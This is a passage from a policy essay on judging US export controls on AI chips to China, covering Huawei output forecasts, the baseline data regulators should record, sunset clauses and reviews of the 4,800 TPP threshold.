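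Supporters also have to say when they expect the delayed effect to arrive, or no result could count against them. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's computing output to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If its output that year is well above that, supporters will have been wrong about how much the controls hold Huawei back.

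### What to record before a rule takes effect

A regulator can answer many of these questions cheaply if it collects the right data before companies begin to react. For a rule on AI chips, it should record:

- how many controlled chips the target country has, by type, and how many its companies rent abroad
- orders on their way, and stocks of chips, memory and spare parts
- prices of the same chips inside and outside the country
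- domestic chip output, including how much of it uses foreign parts
- the lag of the country's best models on tests that developers have not seen
- home suppliers' sales, research spending and employment, and those of similar companies that the rule will not affect

A government that adopts a rule should write down what it expects to happen with and without it. An official might predict that the best Chinese model will be five months behind in two years without a new rule and nine months behind with it. If the lag turns out to be five months, the official has to explain why. Without that forecast, anyone can claim afterwards that the rule worked because the lag would otherwise have been one month.

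This baseline should predate the announcement, and ideally the first press leaks, because buyers stockpile as soon as they expect a rule. Officials should also log other events, such as a new distillation safeguard or a Chinese import ban.

The Malaysian rental shows why a regulator needs data on customers as well as on licences. If the operator stops renting 1,000 chips to the Singapore subsidiary, BIS might record a reduction of 15.8 million TPP, even if the subsidiary now rents the same number of chips from two other operators.

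### Sunset clauses and threshold reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the government renews it. This shifts the burden of proof from critics to officials, who have to show that the rule is worth keeping. The clause works best if it specifies the evidence in advance. For example, it could require BIS to publish the forecast and the result side by side and explain any large difference.

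A control's sunset date has to allow for delays. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. With a one-year sunset, reviewers would have seen Huawei's chip output rise by about 60 percent in 2025, largely because it already had foreign parts. Production adds a further delay. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor. Three years would be a more sensible minimum for judging that control, with yearly reports in between.

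With an expiry date, the target also knows how long it has to hold out and has something to bargain over. Controls can also continue past their expiry date. Congress put an expiry date in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and repeatedly let the act lapse, but presidents used emergency powers to continue the controls for most of the years from 1994 until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A sunset clause should therefore specify whether the government may reissue the same rule under another law.

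Threshold reviews address a narrower problem, which is that a limit fixed in computing power covers more ordinary products as chips improve. In the late 1990s, US controls on computers for countries such as China started at 2,000 million theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the government had raised one of the main limits to 190,000 million. Congress required presidents to justify such increases and wait before they took effect, which gave lawmakers time to object but meant the limits lagged behind the computers on the market.

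A review of today's limit of 4,800 TPP could ask whether China already makes chips above it. It does, because the Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP

A rule that automatically lifted controls on any chip as good as China's best would therefore raise the limit to 8,000. But Huawei will make only about 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026, far fewer than Chinese developers want, so American exports of equally good chips would add a great deal to China's supply. Reviewers should raise the limit only when Chinese factories can make such chips in the quantities their customers would otherwise import.
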